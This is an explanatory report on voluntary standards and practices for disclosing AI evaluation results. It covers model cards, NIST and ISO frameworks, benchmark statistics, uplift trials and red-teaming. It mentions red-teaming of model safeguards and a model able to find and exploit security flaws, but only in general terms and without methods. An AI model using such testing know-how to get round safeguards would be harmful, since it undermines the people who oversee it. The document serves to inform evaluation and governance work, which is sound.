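# Voluntary frameworks for disclosing AI evaluations and their limits

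## What is an evaluation disclosure, and in what sense is it voluntary?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold when someone tries to get past them. Companies test the models they build before and after release, and government institutes, universities and specialist firms test them too. An evaluation disclosure is the information a tester shares with outsiders, usually a result and some detail about how the tester arrived at it. Testers have mostly decided for themselves how much detail to give. Since 2023, standards bodies, government institutes and researchers have written voluntary frameworks that recommend what to measure, record and make public.

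### What a score leaves out

Suppose a developer gives its new model 100 questions in graduate-level science and announces on release day that the model scored 83%. The figures match a worked example in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government's department for innovation and industry. Some of the 83 is luck. By ISED's calculation, a fresh set of similar questions could plausibly have given anything from 74% to 89%. Luck aside, the reader of the announcement still does not know:

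- Which version of the model answered, and which company was hosting it. The same model can perform quite differently from one host to another, because some hosts compress models or shorten the text they can take in.
- What the model received along with each question. The wording of the instructions matters, and so does the amount of reasoning the developer allowed. A model with web access may simply find the answers to a public test.
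- How the developer marked the answers. An answer key is enough for multiple choice, but for written answers the marker may be a scientist or a second AI model working from a rubric, and AI markers can make systematic mistakes.
- How many attempts the model had at each question, and how the developer combined them.
- Whether the questions were already in the model's training data.
- What else the developer ran. There may have been six other science tests with worse results, or twenty earlier versions of the prompt.

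*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) includes most of these items. It is a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network), a group of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union.

The number of attempts is one such choice, and it can change a score substantially. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in half of its attempts. If the developer averages over attempts, the question earns half a point. If the developer allows five attempts and counts any success, the chance of a full point is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Both rules are legitimate if the developer discloses which one it used. Someone worried about an attacker who can ask the same thing hundreds of times has good reason to count the best attempt, while a hospital choosing an assistant for its staff cares about the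 typical one.

### The main kinds of test

The 100 science questions are a benchmark, which is an evaluation made of a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The AAIMES Network uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, but notes that others call this a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and to use for comparing models, which is why they make up so much of what developers publish.

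The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as a systematic search by people assigned to find a system's vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. Programs can do part of the work, for instance by sending a model thousands of forbidden requests and counting the refusals. Red-teaming typically produces a list of weaknesses, whose length depends on the attackers' skill and how much time they had. A red team may find nothing because the model is robust or because the team spent little time testing it.

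In a human uplift study, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either an AI system or ordinary tools such as web search, then compare how well the two groups do a task. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the name a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

One such trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience a set of laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had the internet, and 77 of them also had the leading AI models of the time. Four of those 77 completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The group with AI probably got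 further through the intermediate steps. Those models are now out of date, so the result does not show how much current ones can help a novice. But models of that generation were already beating experts on written biology benchmarks, so a disclosure with only the benchmark scores would have given readers a very different picture from one that included the trial.

The word "uplift" can mean different things in different disclosures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al., 2026) compares how leading organisations use it and finds that their definitions conflict. The research institute RAND means any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI institute has used it to mean help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI, on the rare occasions when it used the term, meant the change in performance from one version of a model to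 the next, with no human participants involved. Two companies could therefore both report "limited uplift" after measuring different things.

Elicitation is the effort a tester spends on drawing out a model's best performance, through better prompts, extra tools, further training or repeated tries. It affects the result of every kind of test. A tester who does too little of it underestimates the model. A tester can also overestimate the model by trying many prompts and reporting the best one's score on the same questions used to choose it. The AAIMES Network counts this among the most common and consequential elicitation mistakes, and advises testers to set aside questions that they do not look at until the prompt is final. If our developer tuned its prompt on all 100 science questions, its 83% score is probably too high.

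### Where disclosures appear, and who reads them

Developers disclose evaluations mainly in model reports, the documents they publish about a model and its evaluations. Companies call these model cards, system cards or technical reports. Results also appear in blog posts, press releases and leaderboards (public rankings of models by score), which makes it hard to find them all. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of what is known about bias, privacy and other social effects of AI models, had to draw on 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely the work of third parties.

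In a safety framework, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers publish the test results later and refer back to the framework. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reported in September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI explained the level in a sentence or two, saying that with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Some developers also answer standard questionnaires, such as the one on companies' risk practices run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Outside testers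 such as the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR also publish reports, sometimes after working with the developer.

The readers of these disclosures are as varied as the documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute, mentions business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the technical staff who build AI into other products. Regulators read disclosures too, because the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help identify the models that pose risks to society at large. Researchers look for flaws in the tests, and the public mostly sees the results in headlines. Few of these people will ever run the tests themselves. Reuel and colleagues note that people commonly choose a model on its reported results, partly because reading them takes no computing power, and a buyer who does this has only the disclosure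 to rely on.

### How the model report began

The original proposal, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), suggested that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages, like the datasheets that electronics manufacturers supply with components. Nearly all of its nine authors worked at Google, and they presented it at a conference in January 2019. They were concerned that models performed worse for some groups of people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation that customers received, if any, contained little information about these failures.

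The model card proposed by Mitchell and colleagues had nine sections, running from basic details and intended use to caveats. Its main content was test results broken down by group, such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of these. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that the cards would be read by policymakers and by people affected by a model's decisions, who might use them to seek a remedy. They left developers a good deal of discretion. They acknowledged that the training data section might not be possible to provide in practice, and said that the model details section did not require developers to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques.

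Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 of them and found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Other documentation formats from the same years were less widely adopted. Reuel and colleagues suspect this is because developers did not want to reveal possibly unlawful use of training data.

The report for a leading model today is much longer than two pages. The system card for GPT-6 Astra opens with cyber capabilities and includes a suite of alignment evaluations, which test whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Its change log lists additions made after the release on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, OpenAI added a note about alignment evaluations it had since updated, with results on the new versions in an appendix. On 29 September, it added another appendix on a product built with the model. Anyone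 who quotes a figure from such a document should give the date they read it.

### Testing, documenting and publishing

Running a test, keeping a record of it and publishing the record are separate acts, though people often group them together as "transparency about evaluations". A developer can do any of them well and the next one badly.

Researchers sometimes run tests without publishing the results. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about 16 human uplift studies. Nine of the studies were public, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three for proprietary or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so we can infer little from this sample about how many such studies companies leave unpublished. If a model report gives no result for a test, it may be that nobody ran the test, or that somebody ran it and did not publish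 the result.

Documentation is the internal record of an evaluation. The AAIMES Network advises testers to keep every input and output, any scores given by an AI judge, the model version, the host, the exact version of the testing code and all the settings, along with the configurations they tried and dropped. It also recommends preregistration, which means writing down and approving the experiment's plan before testing begins. Hong and colleagues did this for their laboratory trial, so readers can check that the main outcome they reported was the one they planned to measure. A developer could keep all these records and show them to no one. Without them, though, the developer may be unable to say a year later where its 83% came from, and an auditor would have nothing to examine.

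Publishing has degrees of its own. Reuel and colleagues graded reports from 0 to 3:

| Grade | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for a problem |
| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method |
| 3 | Enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context |

"83%", with the name of the benchmark attached, would earn a 2.

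How much detail a disclosure should include depends on who will read it. ISED distinguishes what a tester should tell the public, what it should tell trusted bodies such as government institutes, and what the developer of the tested model needs to know to fix it. A full account of how testers broke through a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. Published test questions may end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. In these cases, ISED recommends withholding the material and describing in general terms how the testers made and checked it. That advice is sensible, but readers may be unable to tell whether a company withheld material to protect the public or to protect itself.

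### Four degrees of "voluntary"

The weakest degree of commitment is guidance that anyone may ignore. In January 2026 NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark testing whose stated aim is to further the "voluntary adoption" of consistent practices. Companies don't sign up to it, so a company that ignores it breaks no promise, and one that follows only part of it need not say what it left out.

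A consensus standard places more demands on a company once the company invokes it. Experts from industry, government and research agree on the text in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and each company decides whether to adopt it. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A company's claim to conform can be false, and an auditor can check it by comparing the company's practice with the text clause by clause. Customers can also write conformity into a contract, and it is then voluntary only in that the company chose to sign.

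With a public promise, the company writes the terms itself. The main examples are safety frameworks, which 12 companies published or updated in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most take an if-then form, in which the company promises to put certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Outsiders can hold the company to what it published, but the company can revise the text, and the usual consequence of breaking a promise is a loss of reputation.

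The strongest degree is a code that a company may choose as its way of meeting a law, such as the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A developer can decline to sign, but it must then show by some other means that it complies with the AI Act. The AAIMES Network notes that the code's safety and security chapter requires signatories' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result comes from what the tester thinks it comes from), external validity (the result holds outside test conditions) and reproducibility.

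A company can be under different degrees of obligation to test, document and publish. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and Paskov and colleagues cite state laws in California and New York that require public reporting of safety evaluations. According to Bengio and colleagues, most other risk-management initiatives remain voluntary. So a developer may be required by a regulator to test for dangerous capabilities, have promised its customers a model report, and still be free to publish a science benchmark score without the version number, prompt or number of attempts.

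## Who writes the voluntary frameworks, and what do they say about measurement?

A handful of organisations write most of the voluntary frameworks. In the United States the main author is NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. Internationally, experts write consensus standards in ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The OECD runs the G7 governments' questionnaire for AI developers, and government AI institutes publish joint guidance through the AAIMES Network. Most of these texts are about how an organisation handles risk, and measurement is one part of that. Their provisions for companies are far more often about measuring things and keeping records than about publishing anything.

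### Names that have changed

NIST's centre for testing AI models started as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Documents under any of the three names, including the draft on benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2, come from the same centre.

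The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since refocused on the science behind evaluations. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Many US government titles now include the words "super intelligence" because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under the order, agencies are to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their websites, reports and policy documents (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). For now the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, so a federal document about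 "SI" covers the same technology as an earlier one about "AI". AI companies, however, typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. She reported in December that some agencies were still using "AI".

Agencies do not have to rename older documents. For example, NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. The order also asked the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition within 60 days, so the two terms may not stay equivalent.

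CAISI, the US government's main author of guidance on AI evaluations, has had other upheavals. 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian news story based on Associated Press reporting, reports that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. In April 2026 the centre lost a new director within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August, Congress began asking why it no longer published its reports on the safety of AI systems.

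### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The best-known American text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), predates all of this. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST published it in January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts. It is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, so it has to suit a hospital buying scheduling software as well as a frontier developer. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept.

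The central part of the framework, reproduced in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), is a list of 72 outcomes called subcategories. They fall under four functions:

- **Govern** (19 outcomes) covers policies, responsibilities, training and the organisation's attitude to risk. It runs through the other three functions.
- **Map** (18) establishes what the system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. At the end of this step, the organisation should know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead.
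- **Measure** (22) covers testing and monitoring of the risks found under Map.
- **Manage** (13) covers what to do about those risks. The organisation can reduce a risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it, and it should have plans for incidents and for switching a system off.

Each outcome is a sentence or two describing how things should be. For example, Measure 2.1 reads "Test sets, metrics, and details about the tools used during TEVV are documented." TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) is NIST's term for the ways of checking an AI system. The table shows how six of the Measure outcomes apply to the developer from the previous section, whose model scored 83% on 100 science questions.

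| Outcome | What the organisation does | What our developer might have on file |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Measures the most significant risks first, and documents those it will not or cannot measure | A note that nobody tested whether the model gives dangerous laboratory advice |
| Measure 1.3 | Involves internal experts from outside the front-line development team, independent assessors, or both | The reviewers' names and comments |
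| Measure 2.1 | Documents test sets, metrics and tools | The 100 questions, the scoring rule and the testing code |
| Measure 2.3 | Shows how the system performs in conditions similar to those of deployment | Results with the same instructions and web access that customers will have |
| Measure 2.5 | Documents how far the results can be generalised | A warning that good exam answers may not mean good research advice |
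| Measure 2.13 | Evaluates whether its metrics and testing processes work | A comparison of the AI marker's grades with a scientist's |

A developer that did all this would hold most of the information missing from its announcement, but it would not have to share any of it. Of the 22 Measure outcomes, 14 contain the word "documented" and none mentions publication. NIST's introduction to the function calls for an "open and transparent process" and for "formalized reporting", but doesn't specify who should receive the reports. Two outcomes elsewhere in the core come closer to disclosure, though neither mentions test results. Under Govern 4.2, teams document the risks of their technology and communicate about its impacts "more broadly". Under Manage 4.3, organisations inform the people concerned, including affected communities, about incidents and errors.

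Measure 1.3 is similarly loose about who does the checking. NIST says independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest, but the outcome calls for internal experts "and/or" independent assessors, so a colleague from another team is enough to satisfy it.

One reason for this looseness is that disclosure rules differ between industries, and NIST tells organisations to follow whatever their own sector requires. Another is that a method would have been hard to prescribe when, as NIST noted in 2023, there was a lack of agreement on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk. NIST also warned that simple measures can be gamed or relied on in unexpected ways. It recognised that the company that develops a system may not be open about the metrics it used, which makes the risk harder to measure for the company that deploys it. The core deals with this mostly from the deploying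 company's side, through outcomes on monitoring third-party software, data and models.

The NIST framework is a weak basis for public claims because organisations may choose which of its outcomes to adopt. NIST says the outcomes are not a checklist. A company that adopted five of the 72 could announce that it "uses the NIST framework", and the claim would be hard to disprove.

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies or sectors in documents called profiles. In July 2024, it published a profile for generative AI with help from a public working group, which concentrated on governance, content provenance (tracing where content came from), testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. The profile is more specific than the core, but its actions are still only suggestions. Of the four priorities, incident disclosure is most clearly aimed at informing others, and it concerns things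 that go wrong rather than test scores.

Both texts predate a change of government. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called on NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to slides by NIST (2026). The clearest target is Govern 3, a category about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, may also change. The instruction does not mention the outcomes on documenting tests.

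In March 2026 the slides listed the revised framework among work still to come. The page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still describes version 1.0 as under revision, though NIST added a proposal in April for a profile on critical infrastructure. NIST will update the Playbook, a companion guide with suggested tactics for each outcome, after the framework itself, according to a notice on the Playbook's measurement section, *Measure*. Companies that adopt the framework today are using the 2023 text without knowing how much of it NIST will keep.

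### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

An auditor can check a company against ISO/IEC 42001, which is hard to do with the NIST framework. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. Like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, it sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. To conform, a company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

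The standard requires the company to organise its own measurement by deciding what to monitor, which methods to use and when to review the results. An annex lists controls (specific safeguards or procedures), some of which concern the verification and validation of AI systems. The company compares its own controls with the list and has to justify any listed control it leaves out.

A separate certification body, not ISO, issues the certificate after reviewing the company's documents, interviewing staff and sampling records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

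If the developer of our science model had such a certificate, it would be evidence that the company has a procedure for testing models and that an outsider found signs of staff following it. The auditor might have checked that someone had approved the plan for the 100-question test and stored the results, but would not have run the questions again. The standard contains no pass mark against which to judge 83%. A company can hold a valid certificate and still use a poor benchmark if its procedure allows it.

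A certificate covers the activities named on it, which may be only part of the company's business. Outsiders usually see the certificate but not the audit report. A buyer who wants to know how well a model performs will also need the test results.

### The Hiroshima Process questionnaire

In October 2023, under the Hiroshima Process, the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The OECD turned the code into a reporting framework, which it launched in February 2025. Any organisation that develops such systems can answer the framework's questions, and the OECD posts the answers online.

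The questions come under seven headings:

1. Identifying and evaluating risks
2. Managing risks and information security
3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems
4. Governance and incident management
5. Authentication and provenance of content
6. Research on AI safety and on risks to society
7. Advancing human and global interests

Measurement comes up mainly under the first heading, where one question asks how the organisation tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development, for instance through red-teaming. Under the third, organisations answer whether they publish reports on their systems' capabilities and limitations. These questions are about practice and are answered in prose, so our developer could describe its testing programme at length and answer every question truthfully without mentioning the 83%.

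Twenty organisations took part in the first round, in April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT. In September 2025 the OECD published a review of their answers. It found that organisations were increasingly using methods such as adversarial testing to evaluate risks, but that watermarks and similar tools for marking AI-generated content were still uncommon outside the large technology companies. Because the review relied on the organisations' own accounts, it is much more useful for learning which practices companies consider normal than for finding out how thoroughly any one of them tests its models.

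### From zero draft to international standard

A new consensus standard takes a long time to produce. NIST says it is hard to produce AI standards quickly enough to keep up with the technology while also getting the contributions they need from many kinds of people who do not usually take part in standards work. Its attempted solution is the "zero draft", a thorough draft that it prepares with public input before a standards committee takes up the subject.

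One of the first two zero drafts is about the public documentation of AI models and datasets. Its path shows how many decisions lie between a good draft and a published standard:

1. In March 2025, NIST announced the zero drafts project and asked which topics to start with.
2. It chose documentation as one of them and published an outline for comment.
3. In July 2026 it released a full draft, NIST AI 300-1, or Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. The comment period ran until 16 September.
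4. After revising the text, NIST will submit it to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in the international work.
5. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose it as a new project to SC 42, the subcommittee of ISO and IEC responsible for AI standards. SC 42 then decides whether to accept it.
6. If it does, experts from the member countries rewrite the text until they reach consensus, and the national bodies vote on it.

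ISO usually estimates about three years from proposal to publication. If INCITS/AI makes its proposal in 2027 and there are no delays, the standard would be published around 2030, several generations of models from now. It may also differ substantially from the draft. NIST does not plan to maintain the document after submitting it, and expects to be "just one voice among many" in both committees.

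Amironesei and Dunietz explain that "shall", in a text like the draft, only sets a condition for claiming conformity. If the final standard said "the report shall state the number of attempts per question", a developer could leave the number out without breaching anything, unless it claimed that its report conformed. The draft uses "should" for recommendations, "may" for things the standard permits, and "can" for what is technically possible. Outsiders can hold a company only to the "shall" sentences, and the draft has few of them.

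The second zero draft, on testing, is further behind. NIST has published only an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). NIST thinks the field is changing too quickly for the standard to recommend particular test methods, so the standard is meant to settle the vocabulary instead. In the outline, *evaluation* is the general term for determining how far something meets a set of criteria. *Testing* is evaluation by a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. *Verification* checks a system against its specifications, and *validation* checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use.

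The 83% score on the 100 questions is a test result. If the developer had promised a customer at least 80%, the score would also help verify that it had kept the promise. It would not validate the model for a hospital, because validation requires knowing how the hospital's staff would use it. NIST observes that the developer understands the model but is unlikely to know all its uses, while the user knows the use but lacks the developer's technical insight. It therefore calls documentation "especially critical" when evaluation results pass from one party to another. The recipient also needs to understand that many findings are only probabilities and that results go out of date.

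SC 42 has produced little on these subjects so far. In its 2024 plan for international standards work, NIST noted that relatively few of the subcommittee's projects were about measurement. None dealt with measuring how AI systems already in use affect society.

### Assessments made to measure

While the standard on testing is being prepared, NIST has proposed a method that organisations could use sooner. The draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2), came out in August 2026 and was open for comment until 6 October. It describes a four-stage procedure for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The resulting assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", tests an AI system with a set of Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

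The draft is broader than NIST AI 800-2. NIST intends the draft for assessing the real-world outcomes of everything from simple statistical models to agents. For example, a hospital could use it to plan an assessment that combines a benchmark with a ward trial to find out whether an AI note-taker saves nurses time.

Tailored assessments are hard to compare, which is a drawback for disclosure. A second hospital with different objectives would design a different assessment. Fixed benchmark scores are easier to compare but may have little to do with how a particular reader uses the system. NIST presents the method mainly as a way for organisations to learn about their own systems, and comparability matters less for that purpose.

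### How to tell whether a standard works

There is no agreed way to tell whether any of these documents achieves its aims. In February 2024, an advisory committee recommended that NIST start a project to measure the value and impact of standards. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) sketches one way to do this for AI. Julia Lane, an economist and professor emerita at New York University, wrote the report under an agreement with NIST, which published it as GCR 26-069. It proposes a general approach and does not evaluate any existing standard.

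Lane recommends starting with a theory of change, an explicit account of how the work is supposed to lead from inputs through activities, outputs and outcomes to goals. For the documentation standard, the inputs might be experts' time, and the activities might be drafting and consultation. The output would be the published text. The outcome might be that more developers report how they ran their tests, and the goal might be that buyers choose models using better information. Writing this down lets people decide in advance what to measure at each step.

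The hard part is showing that the standard caused the change. If model reports become more detailed in the five years after the standard appears, new disclosure laws or more demanding customers might be responsible. Comparing companies that adopt the standard with those that don't is also risky, because careful companies are more likely to adopt it. Lane advises measuring before the standard takes effect and, where randomisation is impossible, constructing a comparison group. Reuel and colleagues graded reports on social impacts from 0 to 3, and those grades could be one such starting measurement, though only for that subject.

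A full study of this kind can be expensive, especially if it involves a randomised trial, but researchers can save a good deal by using existing data. Lane cites a figure from a different context, where a US task force planning a national AI research facility recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation. That is a little over 1% of the facility's proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years.

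Cheaper studies could look at whether anyone uses a standard and finds it practical. Low adoption would be informative, but the reason for it would matter. Companies may not have heard of the standard, which better publicity could fix. Or the standard may not suit its purpose, which Lane thinks its authors could address when they first set their goals.

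## What do the reporting standards ask an evaluator to publish?

A company can follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework or hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without publishing a single test result. A set of documents written since 2025 deals with evaluation reports. NIST has drafted three, on benchmarks, public documentation for models, and human uplift studies. The Canadian department ISED has published advice for all kinds of evaluators, in a series by members of the AAIMES Network. STREAM, written by a group of researchers, is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

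### NIST AI 800-2: running and reporting a benchmark

NIST wrote AI 800-2 for the technical staff who run benchmarks, whether they work for a developer, a company that deploys AI or an outside tester. The draft came out on 30 January 2026 and has nine practices in three stages. Testers first define their objectives and choose benchmarks. Then they design the test, run it and look for bugs. Finally, they analyse and report the results.

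Only the last stage is about reporting, but what a tester can report depends on the earlier two. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST wants testers to write down what they are trying to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures the capability directly or serves as a proxy. Our developer might write that it wants to know whether its model can help research chemists, and that the 100 science questions are a proxy because answering exam questions is a small part of research. The developer should also record the test settings, among which NIST treats internet access as especially important.

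First, NIST recommends reporting a confidence interval or a standard error with a score to show its uncertainty. It distinguishes two sources of variation. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and the questions are a sample of those the tester could have asked. The size of the error bar depends on which of these the tester counts.

Suppose the model always gets 70 of the 100 questions right, always gets four wrong and has an even chance on the other 26. It will average 83%. If V is the spread in the model's chance of success from one question to another (here 0.076), W is the average randomness within a question (0.065), *n* is the number of questions and *k* is the number of attempts at each, then the standard error on a fresh set of similar questions is √((V + W/*k*)/*n*). This gives:

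- 3.8 percentage points with one attempt per question
- 3.0 points with five attempts, averaged
- 2.8 points with an unlimited number of attempts

Only a longer test can bring the error much lower. If the developer cares only about these 100 questions, V drops out, and the standard error for one attempt each is 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so the developer could honestly print "83%, plus or minus 5" or "83%, plus or minus 7.5". The narrower interval describes how far the score might move if the developer ran the same test again, while the wider one describes how well the model does on questions of this kind, which is usually what a reader wants to know. The developer has to state in the report which one it is giving.

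NIST warns that even the wider interval may not account for factors such as prompt format, which can also change the score. A separate document, AI 800-3, describes NIST's more precise statistical method. In a list of open research questions, NIST notes that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars altogether.

The second reporting practice is sharing details and data. NIST suggests that testers consider publishing results for each question as well as the total. In an example from ISED, one model scores 83 out of 100 and another scores 87, but their intervals overlap, so the difference may be luck. Results for each question would show whether the second model got everything the first one did plus four more, or whether each got many questions right that the other got wrong. The first case would be stronger evidence of a real improvement, though four questions are still very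 few.

NIST also lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did during a test, as an emerging practice. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study the reliability of AI agents describe testing agents on a customer service benchmark and using an AI auditor to check each transcript against a list of rules. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation for every model, and the final scores alone would not have revealed it.

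The third practice is to make "qualified claims", which means claiming no more than the test supports. "Our model has PhD-level scientific knowledge" is an unqualified claim. A qualified version might be "Our model scored 83%, with a margin of error of about seven points, on 100 graduate-level science questions, with no web access and one attempt at each."

NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 and said it did not plan to publish them, but some commenters published their own. The Princeton University researchers argued that the draft focuses too much on accuracy. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily from the models released in early 2024 to those released in late 2025, but reliability, meaning mainly whether a model behaves consistently and copes with small changes, improved only marginally. The researchers want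 every test to require repeated runs, whereas under the draft testers balance the number of attempts against cost. They also want reports to include the worst outcomes as well as the average. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough only if a person checks its work.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, and 17 other organisations also objected. They tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer homebuyers towards different houses depending on their race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) concludes that the highest-stakes decisions come in the first stage, when testers choose what to measure. A well-run evaluation can still miss discrimination if nobody set out to look for it. The groups asked NIST to recommend that testers in fields such as housing, lending and health care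 report results separately for legally protected groups, and to require monitoring after a system goes into use.

The criticism seems fair to me as a matter of disclosure, but it applies beyond civil rights, because a tester can follow all nine practices and still say nothing about the risk a particular reader cares about. NIST may yet add to the text. In July, the AAIMES Network's guide still cited the January draft, and no final version had appeared by early December 2026.

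### NIST AI 300-1: the public record of a model

AI 800-2 covers a test, while AI 300-1, a draft by Amironesei and Dunietz, covers the document the public reads. Its template for documenting a model has eight main fields: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only the identifying descriptors are required. Governance is recommended, and the other six, including evaluation, are optional.

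That template has to suit every organisation and every kind of model, from a small program that predicts loan defaults to a leading chatbot, so Amironesei and Dunietz kept it as flexible as possible. They added a more detailed version, the default profile, for ordinary use. It raises evaluation from optional to recommended and divides it into smaller fields:

| Evaluation field | Status in the default profile | What a developer would put there |
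|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Recommended | How it tested the model, and whether people, programs or both did the work |
| Datasets | Recommended | A description of each set of test questions |
| Metrics and results | Recommended | Scores, particularly on established benchmarks |
| Performance limitations | Recommended if tests found limits that users might not notice | Where the model does badly |
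| Risk and impact analyses | Recommended if the public record links harm to this model or similar ones | Known risks and the evidence for them |
| Third-party evaluation | Optional | Who tested the model, for what, and with how much access |
| Quantitative and qualitative analyses | Optional | Further results, including breakdowns |
| Robustness | Optional | Results under unusual or hostile conditions |
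| Reliability | Optional | Confidence intervals and other measures of stability |

A recommended field is one that a developer should normally fill in but can leave empty and still validly claim conformity. Under the default profile, a conforming document must identify the model, describe it briefly and give the document's own version number. If outsiders can use the model under particular terms, the document must also give the licence. A few other details, such as a planned retirement date, are compulsory only where they apply. Our developer could therefore publish a single page with no test results, claim conformity to the default profile, and announce the 83% in a blog post.

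If the developer does include the 83% in the document, it must put the result in the evaluation field. A developer that documents evaluations separately for several uses must also label which use each group of results concerns. The document would still conform without the margin of error, the prompt or the number of attempts, and the default profile doesn't require the developer to report the other tests it ran.

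It is odd that reporting reliability is optional, since Amironesei and Dunietz themselves explain that this information lets readers judge whether claims are "stable enough to support deployment decisions". In AI 800-2, by contrast, NIST makes reporting uncertainty one of its main practices. Results broken down by group are also optional, although they were the main content of the original model card.

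Amironesei and Dunietz give reasons for caution about detail. Detailed documents take longer to write and keep up to date, and can overwhelm readers who are not experts. They may also reveal trade secrets or help attackers. A company's internal records will often be more thorough than what it releases, which Amironesei and Dunietz regard as normal.

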